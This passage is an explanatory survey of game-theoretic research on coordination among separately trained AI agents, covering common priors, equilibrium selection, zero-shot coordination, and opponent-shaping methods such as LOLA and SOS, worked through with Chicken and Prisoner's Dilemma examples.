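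The choice of equilibrium can greatly affect the players' payoffs. In the single-round equilibrium of the Samaritan game, the helper helps, the recipient shirks, and both get 0. In the equilibrium Kang calls cooperative, the recipient works, the helper gets 2, and the recipient gets −1. The recipient keeps working only because the helper would otherwise stop helping, leaving the recipient with −2.

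## Common priors and agents trained apart

An agent's beliefs about its partner can decide which role it takes, and two agents with incompatible beliefs can collide. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming a common prior, meaning that all agents start from the same beliefs. This assumption is less safe for agents trained separately by different developers, which may also have learned conflicting conventions.

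### One prior, different information

The common-prior assumption goes back to John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967–68). In the version that Aumann uses, the model begins with a list of possible states of the world. Each state specifies everything an agent might be uncertain about, including what the other agents do. Each agent has a prior, which is a probability distribution over the states, and receives some information about which state is the true one. With *n* agents, the assumption is that

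*p*₁ = *p*₂ = … = *p*ₙ = *p*,

where *p*ᵢ is the prior of agent *i*.

Agents with a common prior can still disagree. Under the best traffic light for Chicken, a driver who sees green is certain that the other has red, while a driver who sees red thinks the probability that the other has red is only 3/4. The drivers agree about how the light works and disagree only because they see different colours.

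Two agents can also have matching beliefs without a common prior. Suppose drivers A and B each always think there is a 10% chance that the other will go straight, so both always go straight. A common prior would have to assign B going straight a probability of 10%, because A believes this in every state, and also 100%, because B does it in every state, so no common prior exists. Two copies of one trained model could be in this position if they make the same mistaken forecast of each other.

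### Aumann's result in Chicken

Aumann proved that agents play a correlated equilibrium if they have a common prior and it is common knowledge that they are rational. An agent is rational if it maximises its expected payoff given its information. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The proof uses the same averaging step as the proof for calibrated forecasts. In every state where driver A goes straight, that action is a best reply to A's beliefs, so it is a best reply on average across those states, weighted by A's prior. The same holds for swerving, and for both of B's actions. Because A and B have the same prior, all these conditions apply to a single distribution over joint actions, which is therefore a correlated equilibrium.

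The drivers need no traffic light, because their private information does the same job.

Let *c* be the prior probability that both drivers go straight, *a* the probability that only A does, and *b* the probability that only B does. When A goes straight, the chance that B does too is *c*/(*a* + *c*). This must be at most 1/4, or A would do better to swerve, so *a* is at least 3*c*. By the same reasoning, *b* is at least 3*c*. The three probabilities add up to at most 1, so 7*c* ≤ 1, and the drivers crash at most one time in seven.

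Without a common prior, the limit disappears. If two drivers each believe the other has less than a 1/4 chance of going straight, both will go straight and crash every time they meet with those beliefs, even though each acts rationally on its beliefs.

Two drivers with different priors can crash even when it is common knowledge that both are rational. Suppose A's prior gives 81% to A alone going straight, 9% to a crash and 10% to B alone going straight, and B's prior is the mirror image. Each driver knows only its own action. In all three states, including the crash, both drivers are playing best replies to their own beliefs, so each can be certain that the other is rational.

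The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* calls a correlated equilibrium "objective" if the agents have a common prior. Aumann calls the version with different priors a subjective correlated equilibrium, and shows that it rules out little. In Chicken, each driver could expect an average payoff close to 40, although no outcome gives the two more than 60 in total. Aumann also gives a zero-sum game in which each player expects to win 3 from the other, because each thinks it has a 2/3 chance of winning a bet of 9.

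The limit of one crash in seven is an average over everything the prior allows, so a common prior is compatible with a single crash but not with a long record of rational drivers crashing in half of their meetings. Asking the drivers about their beliefs might not show whether they share a prior, because a model with a common prior can reproduce any finite number of levels of beliefs about beliefs, provided that the original priors treat the same states as possible.

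### The dispute over the assumption

Aumann's main argument for common priors is that probabilities differ from tastes. People ask experts for probabilities and criticise each other for wishful thinking, but nobody can sensibly ask an expert what their own tastes should be. If two people have always had exactly the same information, Aumann sees no rational basis for them to disagree. Assuming common priors also helps economists isolate the effects of information, since any difference in beliefs must then come from a difference in information.

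Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept personal preferences but not personal probabilities. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, reports that Morris argued most defences of the assumption are pragmatic. One defence is that economists could explain anything if they were free to choose each person's prior. Hédoin replies that they already choose each person's preferences, which is no less arbitrary.

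Financial markets also provide evidence against the common prior assumption. If traders shared a prior, a buyer would take into account what an offer to sell a share revealed about the seller's information. Theorems show that rational people would then not trade merely because they disagreed about the share's value, but people seem to do this all the time.

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) raised the more basic problem of what the prior represents. It could describe the beliefs the agents actually held before they received their private information. But being Bayesian doesn't require them to have agreed then, and it is odd for an agent to assign probabilities to its own actions. Alternatively, the prior could be just a compact way to write down the agents' current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. Gul argues that the prior stage is then meaningless,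 and that neither the common prior assumption nor the theorem's conclusion has a clear interpretation.

Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. If agents with the same information always have the same probabilities, and update them by Bayes' rule, they must have a common prior. Hédoin considers this circular, because the first condition is the common-prior assumption in other words.

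Researchers also disagree about how much can be concluded without a common prior. Mailath and Samuelson (2019) say in *Learning under Diverse World Views* that models with different priors put almost no restrictions on how agents' beliefs relate to one another. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the claim that "anything can happen" and looks for results that still hold. The Chicken example partly supports both positions. Different priors allow any frequency of crashes, but a driver who thinks the other will probably go straight still swerves.

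Trained agents actually go through the earlier stage in Gul's first reading, at the end of training and before they meet their partners. So whether two such agents have the same prior is a factual question about how developers trained them.

### Would shared data be enough?

Large amounts of shared data can lead agents with different priors to nearly the same forecast. Suppose agent A starts as though it had seen one of ten drivers go straight, and agent B as though it had seen nine of ten. Their forecasts that the next driver will go straight are 10% and 90%. If both then observe the same 1,000 drivers, of whom 200 go straight, their forecasts become 19.9% and 20.7%.

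But an agent may have seen very few examples of the kind of partner it now faces. If only five of the drivers in the data were relevant, and one of those went straight, A would put the chance that the other driver goes straight at 13%, and B would put it at 67%. A would then go straight and B would swerve. Their different forecasts happen to give them compatible roles here, but two agents that both started with A's prior would both go straight and crash.

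Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, examine the common argument that enough shared experience removes disagreement. The argument depends on people agreeing about what the data mean. Suppose a log records a driver's past moves as 0s and 1s, with no key showing which digit means straight, and 85% of the entries are 1s. A is 90% sure that 1 means straight, so it forecasts a 78% chance that the driver will go straight. B is 90% sure that 1 means swerve, so it forecasts a 22% chance. A would therefore swerve, and B would go straight. No number of additional entries from the same log would make them agree.

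Hanson (2006) argues that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. If two trained agents knew that their forecasts differed only because of their random starting weights, neither would have a good reason to trust its own forecast more. This suggests that agents could converge by reasoning about how they were made. But converging this way requires much more than shared data, because each agent must know how both agents' priors arose and be willing to revise its own.

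Hédoin's objection also applies here. Two developers could adopt the same sensible rule for choosing priors, but the rule helps agent A predict agent B only if A believes that B uses it too. He discusses the suggestion that people have common priors because they share a culture, and notes that this explanation goes beyond Bayesian rationality. Training on similar text might play a comparable role for language models by making some choices stand out to all of them.

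Even a perfect common prior would not determine which equilibrium the agents play. A prior under which A always goes straight and B always swerves meets Aumann's conditions, and so does one with the roles reversed.

### Two problems for separate developers

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats the choice of which learning agent to deploy as a game between developers. Each developer deploys an agent, which then acts on their behalf, and the developers' payoffs depend on how the agents behave together. Ideally, the agents would be in equilibrium, meaning no developer could gain by deploying a different one, and the payoffs would score highly on some welfare function, which measures how good and fair they are.

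The equilibrium selection problem is that many combinations of agents meet both conditions. Clifton gives the example of repeated Chicken with different payoffs for each player. His figures imply that when player 2 gives way, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1, and that when player 1 gives way, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2. If they take turns, player 1 averages 1.75 and player 2 averages 0.5. If player 1 gives way in twelve rounds out of nineteen, each averages about 0.9. Patient players can sustain either schedule by threatening to punish deviations. If two teams each train agents to play fairly, the agents could still crash because each team's agents learned a different schedule.

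The prior selection problem is that agents may have different beliefs about private information, such as each other's payoffs or abilities. In Clifton's example, one agent, the Threatener, uses a threat to demand resources from another, the Target. The Threatener may or may not be able to commit to carrying out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both.

Suppose the Target loses 20 if it gives in and 100 if the Threatener carries out its threat. The Target gives in if it thinks the chance that the Threatener is committed is above 20%. A Threatener that can commit does so only if it expects the Target to give in. If it thinks the Target puts the chance of commitment at 30%, it commits. But if the Target actually puts that chance at 10%, it expects to lose only 10 by refusing, so it refuses and the Threatener carries out the threat.

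With a common prior, this would not happen. If both agents believed 30%, the Target would give in, and if both believed 10%, the Threatener would not commit. A common prior prevents the worst outcome but doesn't protect the Target from extortion.

Clifton lists three possible remedies:

- The developers build a single agent together.
- They build separate agents but agree on a combination that is in equilibrium and does well by the welfare function.
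- They agree only on procedures for choosing an equilibrium and a common prior, which their agents use when the stakes are high.

The last remedy requires the least agreement, but if the agents simply averaged the beliefs they reported, the Target would gain by understating its belief that the threat is real. Clifton suggests instead that the developers agree in advance on how to score a probability's fit to the data both agents have seen, and that the agents then use the probability with the best score. For example, if 6 of 40 comparable threateners had been committed, 15% would score best under a standard scoring method, and the Threatener would not commit. The developers would still have to agree on which cases are comparable. Clifton also leaves open how an agent should decide when to use the procedure.

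A reader commenting on Clifton's post argued that both problems are cases of not knowing one's partner, and that developers who could coordinate fully would just deploy one agent. Clifton replied that developers could coordinate on important features of their agents so that each agent knows enough about its partner. The two views suggest different work for developers, who can try to make agents' priors and equilibria match in advance or train agents to cope when they don't.

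### Haggling with different priors

Under an informal proposal called infra-Bayesian haggling, agents might reach efficient outcomes without a common prior. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Infra-Bayesianism is an approach to learning in which a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified, and the agent plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

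Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the others behave. It acts on the hypothesis under which it expects the highest reward. When experience contradicts that hypothesis, the agent switches to one with an equal or lower expected reward. The agents therefore start with high demands and gradually lower them.

In repeated Chicken, each driver might begin with the hypothesis that the other always swerves, and so expect to earn 40 a round by driving straight. They crash, and both drop the hypothesis. They then try others, such as that the other driver swerves in most rounds, until their demands are compatible. If they lower their demands at a similar pace, they could both end up swerving for 30 each. If A has far fewer ambitious hypotheses than B, A would lower its demands sooner and could end up always swerving while B drives straight. Different priors would then affect how the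 drivers divide the payoffs, but wouldn't necessarily make the result inefficient.

In the Stag Hunt, the proposers conjecture that both hunters will end up hunting stag if their lists contain enough hypotheses of the form "after I play this particular sequence, the other will hunt stag for as long as I do". With three or more agents, haggling can fail. In one example, two agents settle for 2 each and leave the third with nothing, although an outcome of 3, 3 and 1 was available.

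The proposers have proved only that if one of a patient agent's hypotheses is true, the agent will earn at least what that hypothesis predicts. They conjecture, based on an informal argument, that two such agents will usually reach an efficient outcome. They also assume that agents can always recover from a failed attempt. A few crashes with a payoff of −30 each would matter little to patient drivers, but in Clifton's example, carrying out a single threat might do permanent harm.

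### Good partners that fail with strangers

Conventions can clash even when agents have nothing to be uncertain about except each other's actions. Suppose many pairs of drivers learn Chicken in separate runs. In every run one learns to go straight and the other to swerve, with equal chances of either assignment. In self-play, where agents meet the partners they trained with, they average 20 each. In cross-play, each agent meets one from another run. The four combinations of actions are then equally likely, and the average payoff is

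(30 + 0 + 40 − 30)/4 = 10.

The agents lose half their average payoff, although each behaves exactly as it did in training.

In the Stag Hunt, two gradient learners with random starting points settle on hare in 7/9 of runs and on stag in the other 2/9. Their average payoff is 2.44 in self-play and 1.93 in cross-play. The loss in cross-play is smaller because most runs reach the same convention and a hare hunter does well against any partner.

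In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to avoid arbitrary conventions when agents share one reward. They illustrated it with a game in which two agents each choose one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Agents that train together soon agree on one of the nine levers and earn 1. Agents from different runs have probably agreed on different levers. When paired, they match with probability 1/9, so they earn about 0.11 on average. Other-Play trains each agent with a partner whose labels for interchangeable parts of the game change at random. The nine levers are interchangeable, so choosing one of them earns only 1/9 on average during training too. The tenth lever is unique and earns 0.9, so agents trained separately with Other-Play all learn to choose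 it.

Hu and colleagues also used the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with interchangeable colours. The method improved agents' scores when they played with separately trained partners and with people. It assumes that developers can identify the game's symmetries and that the agents want the same result. If two developers used it in Chicken to maximise the drivers' total payoff, both drivers would always swerve, which is not an equilibrium.

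Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that Other-Play can leave ties between equally good policies that don't work together. For example, in a two-round game where two agents try to pull the same one of two identical levers, they must choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Either rule works perfectly when both agents follow it, and relabelling the levers doesn't affect either rule. But an agent that repeats won't match one that switches. If separate training runs are equally likely to learn either rule, success in the second round after a match falls from 100% in self-play to 50% in cross-play.

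Their solution is to rank the tied policies by a fixed rule that ignores labels and keep the highest. They proved that this is optimal in their formal version of the problem. However, all the developers must use the same ranking rule, which is itself an arbitrary convention of the kind Other-Play was meant to avoid.

### Different ideas of a fair split

Agents can also fail because each has learned a different idea of fairness. In Clifton's version of Chicken, three common standards recommend different schedules, if the players choose only among ways of taking turns:

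| Standard | How often player 1 gives way | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | never | 5, −1 |
| Largest product of gains over what each can guarantee itself | 1/2 of rounds | 1.75, 0.5 |
| Equal payoffs | 12/19 of rounds | 0.9, 0.9 |

Suppose player 1 learned to alternate and player 2 learned to equalise payoffs. In 38 rounds, player 1 goes straight 19 times and player 2 goes straight 24 times. The total is 43, so they crash at least five times however well their schedules line up. If each also learned to punish deviations, every crash could start retaliation in which each player enforces its own version of a fair agreement.

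In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) trained agents in games with several efficient outcomes, where the agents preferred different ones. Agents that cooperated with partners trained on the same notion of fairness often failed to cooperate with partners trained on a different one.

Agents that could follow more than one standard cooperated more. But a partner can exploit an agent that accepts any standard by insisting on the one that favours the partner. If player 1 learned to always go straight, a fully flexible player 2 would accept −1 every round. If player 2 refused to accept this, it would avoid exploitation but would crash with some partners that sincerely held a different view.

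### Training for unfamiliar partners

More recent work tries to make agents less dependent on the partners they trained with. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, blame much of the failure with new partners on free-riding, in which one agent learns to leave the effort to the other. This division of roles is like the one in Chicken. It works in training, but two free-riders from separate runs will each wait for the other to act.

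Their remedy is to make agents averse to uncertainty about what their partners will do. Each agent values its strategy at the minimum, over all the strategies *q* that its partner might play instead, of

(its average payoff against *q*) + (1/*τ*) × KL(*q*, the partner's actual strategy).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* departs from what the partner actually does. A larger *τ* lowers the penalty for departures, so the agent prepares for worse ones. The agents also receive a bonus for randomising, weighted by *ε*, so they take every action with at least a small probability. This matters because the penalty is infinite for an action that the partner never takes.

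In the running Chicken example, suppose *τ* is 0.1 and the other driver goes straight 5% of the time. Going straight still has the higher average payoff, 36.5 against 28.5. But its risk-adjusted value is about −0.2, compared with 23.3 for swerving, so the driver mostly swerves.

Roles can persist under moderate risk aversion. With *τ* = 0.1 and *ε* = 4, there is still an equilibrium in which one driver goes straight about two thirds of the time and the other almost never does. If *τ* rises to 0.3, both drivers swerve more than 99% of the time in every equilibrium. Drivers from separate runs would then earn nearly 30 each in cross-play, compared with 10 for ordinary drivers. But these drivers are predictable, and an opponent that always went straight would earn almost 40 against them.

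Qu and colleagues prove a general bound for two-player games in which the agents share a symmetric reward but each bears its own effort cost. If the agents' risk aversion *τ* is above *C*/*δ*², where *C* depends on the game and on *ε*, their effort costs cannot differ by more than *δ* in equilibrium. Halving this bound therefore requires four times as much risk aversion.

The theorem limits how much the agents' efforts can differ, but it allows both to do little. The Stag Hunt fits this class of games if hunting stag takes 3 more units of effort than hunting hare. When both agents hunt hare, they are in equilibrium and put in equal effort, so neither free-rides. Risk aversion makes this outcome more likely, as in the results of Mohammadi and colleagues described earlier.

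In other games, some risk aversion can raise everyone's payoff. In an example from Qu and colleagues, two robots push an object towards a target. Each robot's loss is half the square of the remaining distance plus half the square of its own effort. Suppose the target is 10 units away. The figures below leave out a constant loss from randomising.

| *τ* × *ε* | Average push by each robot | Payoff to each |
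|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | −11.1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −10 |
| 1 | 5 | −12.5 |

Without risk aversion, each robot does too little because the other shares the benefit of its effort. At a risk aversion of 0.5, they do exactly the amount that is best for them jointly. At 1, they reach the target on average, but the extra effort outweighs the benefit it brings.

Qu and colleagues turned the idea into a training algorithm and compared it with a standard method in which each agent improves its own policy separately. In several collaborative tasks, agents trained with the standard method consistently settled into free-riding equilibria, while agents trained with risk aversion coordinated more reliably with new partners. They report that adding more randomness during training, as Forkel and Foerster proposed in 2025, did not solve free-riding. In some games, risk aversion made agents too cautious and lowered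 their performance. The method also did better in tests with teams of language models, though Qu and colleagues describe these tests as small and preliminary.

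## Agents that steer each other's learning

An agent can influence what another agent learns. The simplest way is to stop adapting and let the other agent adjust.

### The advantage of not adapting

Suppose one driver in Chicken always goes straight and the other uses gradient learning. The learner's rate is 10 − 40 = −30 at every step. With a step size of 0.001, the learner goes from even odds to always swerving in 17 steps. After that, the first driver earns 40 a round and the learner earns 0. Because only the learner adjusts, the pair can only end up at the equilibrium that the first driver prefers.

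Unlike a slow learner, which stays near whichever action it happened to start with, a fixed agent plays the action its designer chose.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* tested such an agent in simulations of several games. The agent knows the payoff table and never learns. It works out the other player's best reply to each of its own actions, then takes the action that leaves it best off after that reply. Its opponents were reinforcement learners, some modified to weigh gains and losses the way psychologists have observed people do. Each run lasted 50,000 rounds.

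In the study's Battle of the Sexes, if the players meet at an event, the one who prefers it receives a payoff of 3 and the other receives 2. If they fail to meet, both receive 0. The fixed agent always goes to its preferred event because it expects the other player to follow it to either one. When the players had no memory of earlier rounds, every kind of learner learned to join the fixed agent there, since joining gave the learner 2 and staying away gave it 0.

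When two of these fixed agents played each other, each went to its own favourite event and waited for the other to follow, so both earned 0 in every round, the worst possible result. Each agent assumes that the other player will respond to it, as a learner would, but another fixed agent does not. The same assumption led to the repeated crashes in Chicken mentioned earlier.

In the Stag Hunt, the same rule led fixed agents to choose stag, which is the better choice if the other hunter will match it. Two fixed agents therefore hunted stag together. Fixed agents also brought every learner to stag, while pairs of ordinary reinforcement learners without memory settled on hare. An agent that does not adapt can therefore lead a learner to a convention that both prefer, as well as push it into the worse role.

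### Shaping the other agent's next step

An agent can also take into account, as it learns, that the other agent is learning too. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that does this. Researchers call the general approach opponent shaping.

Let *V*_A(*x*, *y*) be A's expected payoff when A's strategy is *x* and B's is *y*, and define *V*_B in the same way. An ordinary gradient learner asks how *V*_A changes with *x* if *y* stays where it is. A LOLA agent assumes that B is about to take an ordinary learning step of size *η*, and asks how *x* affects its payoff after that step:

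*V*_A(*x*, *y* + *η* ∂*V*_B/∂*y*).

For small *η*, the slope of this expression with respect to *x* is approximately

∂*V*_A/∂*x* + *η* (∂*V*_B/∂*y*)(∂²*V*_A/∂*x*∂*y*) + *η* (∂*V*_A/∂*y*)(∂²*V*_B/∂*x*∂*y*).

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second adjusts A's gradient for where B will be after its next step. The third shapes that step by moving *x* in the direction that makes B's change better for A. Foerster and colleagues used only the first and third terms, while later versions keep all three.

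With the Chicken payoffs, where *x* and *y* are the probabilities of going straight, the three terms are

(10 − 40*y*) − 40*η*(10 − 40*x*) + 40*η*(30 + 40*x*).

The anticipation term can have either sign. Going straight becomes more attractive to A if B is about to swerve more often, and less attractive if B is about to go straight more often. The shaping term is always positive, because A gains whenever B swerves more and can push B towards swerving by going straight more often.

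Two ordinary learners that start with the same probability never separate. But if A uses LOLA with *η* = 0.001 and B is an ordinary learner, A ends up going straight whatever probability they both start with. If both start at the mixed equilibrium of 1/4, the first two terms are zero, but the shaping term is 1.6, so A starts to go straight more often. B responds by swerving more often, and the gap grows as before.

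The method became known mainly for its results in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Foerster and colleagues had each agent choose its action based on what both had done in the previous round. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of −1 per round, and mutual defection gave −2. After training, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. In 81% of runs, the LOLA agents' behaviour was consistent with tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Unlike an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent can take into account that rewarding cooperation will make its partner cooperate more.

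A LOLA agent needs to know the other agent's parameters, or estimate them from its behaviour. In a harder game with neural-network agents, each agent could collect coins of either colour, but taking a coin of the other's colour hurt the other agent. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they knew each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them.

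### When both agents try to shape

LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, showed how this can hurt both of them. In their example, two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways. Each chooses how hard to pedal forwards and receives

2 × (own force) − (sum of both forces)².

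Two ordinary learners settle where their forces add up to 1 and their payoffs add up to 0. A LOLA rider pedals harder, expecting the other to ease off. When both do this, the forces add up to about 1.3, and each rider's payoff averages about −0.44. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping or SOS, multiplies the shaping term by a number *p* between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. Two rules limit *p*:

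- The complete update must still point in broadly the same direction as the update without shaping, which consists of the ordinary gradient and the anticipation term.
- When the ordinary gradient is close to zero, *p* must be close to zero too, so that shaping doesn't push agents away from a point where they would otherwise settle.

Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS agents converge to a stable resting point if they start near it and take small enough steps, and that they almost never converge to a saddle. In the tandem game, SOS riders averaged 0. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, SOS agents learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA agents did.

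The added stability can reduce an agent's bargaining power. Hutter gives an example in which a proposer divides $10 either equally or 8 to 2 in its own favour, and a responder can reject the unequal offer, leaving both with nothing. Accepting $2 is always better than rejecting it, so an ordinary responder learns to accept. But if the responder accepts less than 5/8 of unequal offers, the proposer does better by offering an equal split. A LOLA responder with a high enough *η* can therefore learn to reject more often, but an SOS responder cannot, because the first rule stops shaping from reversing the direction of its update.

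Correcting LOLA's mistaken assumption about its opponent is not enough to make mutual shaping stable. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, tested whether that assumption explains LOLA's arrogance. They constructed consistent updates, in which each agent correctly accounts for the other's update, including the other's attempt at shaping. They proved that agents using these updates can still move away from stable resting points.

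### Hutter's drivers

Hutter tested both methods on Chicken with the payoffs used here. At each decision, an agent either acts without predicting the other's move or predicts it and responds. Two agents could keep predicting each other forever, so at least 0.1% of the time each must act without predicting. Four probabilities describe an agent: how often it predicts, how often it swerves without predicting, how often it swerves after predicting that the other will swerve, and how often it swerves after predicting that the other will go straight.

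The agents started with nearly random behaviour, played single rounds and updated after each one. Hutter ran each pairing 100 times, with 1,000 gradient steps per run. In every run with two ordinary learners, one ended up always swerving and the other always going straight. Small differences in their starting parameters determined which agent swerved, as in the earlier, simpler calculations.

For the look-ahead agents, Hutter varied *η*, the size of the step that an agent expects the other to take, while keeping the actual step size at 1. (Hutter's rates apply to parameters rather than probabilities, so they cannot be compared with the 0.001 used above.) The table shows the average final payoff to the LOLA agent in each row.

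| | Against rate 1 | Against rate 3 | Against rate 10 | Against rate 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rate 1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **Rate 3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **Rate 10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **Rate 30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

An agent with rate 3 earns 33.0 against an agent with rate 1, which earns 9.8. But agents that look further ahead, with rates of 10 or 30, almost always end up giving way to those with rates of 1 or 3. Hutter's explanation is that an agent with a high rate assumes the other agent will keep moving in its current direction for a long time, an assumption that becomes less accurate the further ahead the agent looks.

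SOS agents could outmanoeuvre each other too. When one with rate 3 met one with rate 1, the first learned to go straight without looking, in effect committing itself in advance, and the second earned 0.

No pair of equals earned close to the 30 each they would get if both swerved. Two LOLA agents with rate 3 earned 21.2 each, with an error margin of nearly 4, which is not measurably better than the 20 that ordinary learners average. At some intermediate rates, two LOLA agents most often both swerved, but two SOS agents split into the usual roles at every rate.

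### Forecasts that keep both drivers going straight

These results come from versions of LOLA and SOS that recalculate the payoffs at the point where the agent expects the other to be. The original versions use a first-order approximation, which assumes that payoffs keep changing at their current slopes. Hutter found that with the original versions and high learning rates, both drivers could learn to go straight, the worst outcome in the game.

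A calculation with plain probabilities shows how a forecast can cause this. Suppose both drivers always go straight, and each looks ahead with *η* = 0.03. B's ordinary rate is −30, so A expects B's probability of going straight to fall by 0.9, from 100% to 10%. Since 10% is below 1/4, A concludes it should keep going straight. B makes the same forecast about A. Neither changes, so they keep crashing, each expecting the other to give way at the next step.

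The anticipation term alone can produce this result. The ordinary gradient of −30 points towards swerving, but anticipation adds 36, making the total +6. SOS therefore doesn't prevent the crash. It checks that shaping hasn't overturned the anticipating update, but here that update already points the wrong way.

Each driver's forecast would be reasonable if the other were an ordinary learner, because an ordinary learner would back off. Two ordinary learners would therefore avoid this crash, but these drivers keep crashing because they are more sophisticated.

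### The same agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Hutter ran the same agents on a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual defection gives each agent 10 and the other payoffs match those in Chicken. Ordinary learners always ended up defecting, even though they could also predict each other. Two LOLA agents with rate 3 earned 29.8 each, almost the 30 they would get from mutual cooperation. An agent with a higher rate than its partner gained no clear advantage, so developers had little reason to compete by making their agents look further ahead.

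The LOLA agents learned to cooperate if they predicted that the other would cooperate, and otherwise to defect often enough that the other gained nothing by exploiting them. Ordinary learners that started with this behaviour lost it after a few hundred steps. Against a partner that mostly copies the move it predicts, an agent does slightly better by always cooperating, which makes it safe for the partner to defect. The shaping term counteracts this drift because it accounts for how unconditional cooperation would teach the partner to defect.

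Even here, the agents settled into slightly different roles. One usually cooperated whether or not it looked, while the other sometimes defected when it acted without looking. Their payoffs differed by less than half a point (28.7 and 29.2 with rate 1). Small initial differences seem to have decided which agent took which role.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent wants the other to switch from defection to cooperation, and both can succeed at once. Each can threaten to defect if the other defects, and it loses nothing by carrying out the threat because defecting is its best reply. In Chicken, each agent wants the other to swerve so that it can go straight, but they can't both succeed. To pressure the other, an agent has to threaten a crash, which would hurt both agents equally.

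### The developers' choice of learning rule

These results can be applied to Clifton's game between developers, with learning rules as the moves. Suppose two developers must each enter an agent in Chicken, and can choose an ordinary learner or one that always goes straight. If two learners are equally likely to get either role, the average payoffs are:

| | Other deploys a learner | Other deploys a fixed agent |
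|---|---|---|
| **Deploy a learner** | 20, 20 | 0, 40 |
| **Deploy a fixed agent** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

This is another game of Chicken. Each developer wants to be the only one with a fixed agent. In the mixed equilibrium, each deploys one with probability 0.4 and earns 12 on average, less than the 20 each would get if both deployed learners. In the 16% of pairings where both agents are fixed, they crash and would keep crashing however long they played.

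If the developers instead choose between LOLA agents with rates 1 and 3, rate 3 earns more whichever rate the other developer picks (33.0 rather than 22.5 against rate 1, and 21.2 rather than 9.8 against rate 3), so both should choose it. Each then gets 21.2, compared with 22.5 if both had chosen rate 1. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the experiment shows only that the competition gains them nothing. The payoffs resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the experiment doesn't establish that both developers end up worse off.

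The tandem game is a clearer case. Hutter found that two SOS riders do better than two LOLA riders, but a LOLA rider exploits an SOS rider. The LOLA rider keeps pushing harder until the forces add up to about 1.3, while the SOS rider eases off whenever they add up to more than 1. Between these totals, the LOLA rider's force rises and the SOS rider's falls by about the same amount, so the gap between their payoffs keeps widening. A developer choosing between the two algorithms therefore does better with LOLA whatever the other developer chooses, but when both choose LOLA, both do worse than if they had chosen SOS. Hutter concludes that we should expect developers who don't coordinate to choose LOLA.

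The developers' interests can also coincide. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tested by Foerster and colleagues, a developer whose opponent used ordinary learning raised its agent's average reward from −1.99 to −1.28 by switching to LOLA. If the other developer also switched, both averages rose to −1.04. Foerster and colleagues also tested an agent that assumed its opponent was using LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it earned −1.17, which was worse than the −1.04 earned by using LOLA.

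Each of these comparisons covers only a few learning rules, so the best rule in one comparison might lose to a rule that was not included. Developers who want to avoid the worse outcomes still face Clifton's selection problem, and they may also be able to predict little about the behaviour a learning rule will produce from the rule itself.

### Learning about a partner during play

LOLA and SOS assume that the other agent learns in a particular way. Other methods avoid this assumption by letting one agent learn slowly while its partner updates many times, so that the slow agent can discover how its behaviour changes the partner. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a built-in assumption about the partner's learning nor this difference in learning speed.

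The agents are sequence models, neural networks that choose each action based on everything that has happened so far in the game. They can adjust to a partner during a game without changing their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. The agents play 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Half of an agent's games are against another learning agent, and the other half are against simple partners. Each simple partner has a randomly drawn probability of cooperating in the first round, and another for each possible result of the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it must work this out from the partner's moves.

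Weis and colleagues trained these agents with a standard reinforcement-learning method and with a new one in which the model also predicts how the game will continue and favours actions that lead to higher predicted rewards. Under both methods, the learning agents cooperated with each other when they had trained with varied partners and had to infer who each partner was. They defected if they had trained only with each other, or if they were told at the start what kind of partner they had.

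Three further experiments suggest why:

1. An agent trained only against the simple partners learned to identify each one and play a best reply to it within a single game.
2. Weis and colleagues then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the partner while keeping the larger share of the gains.
3. When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and they ended up cooperating.

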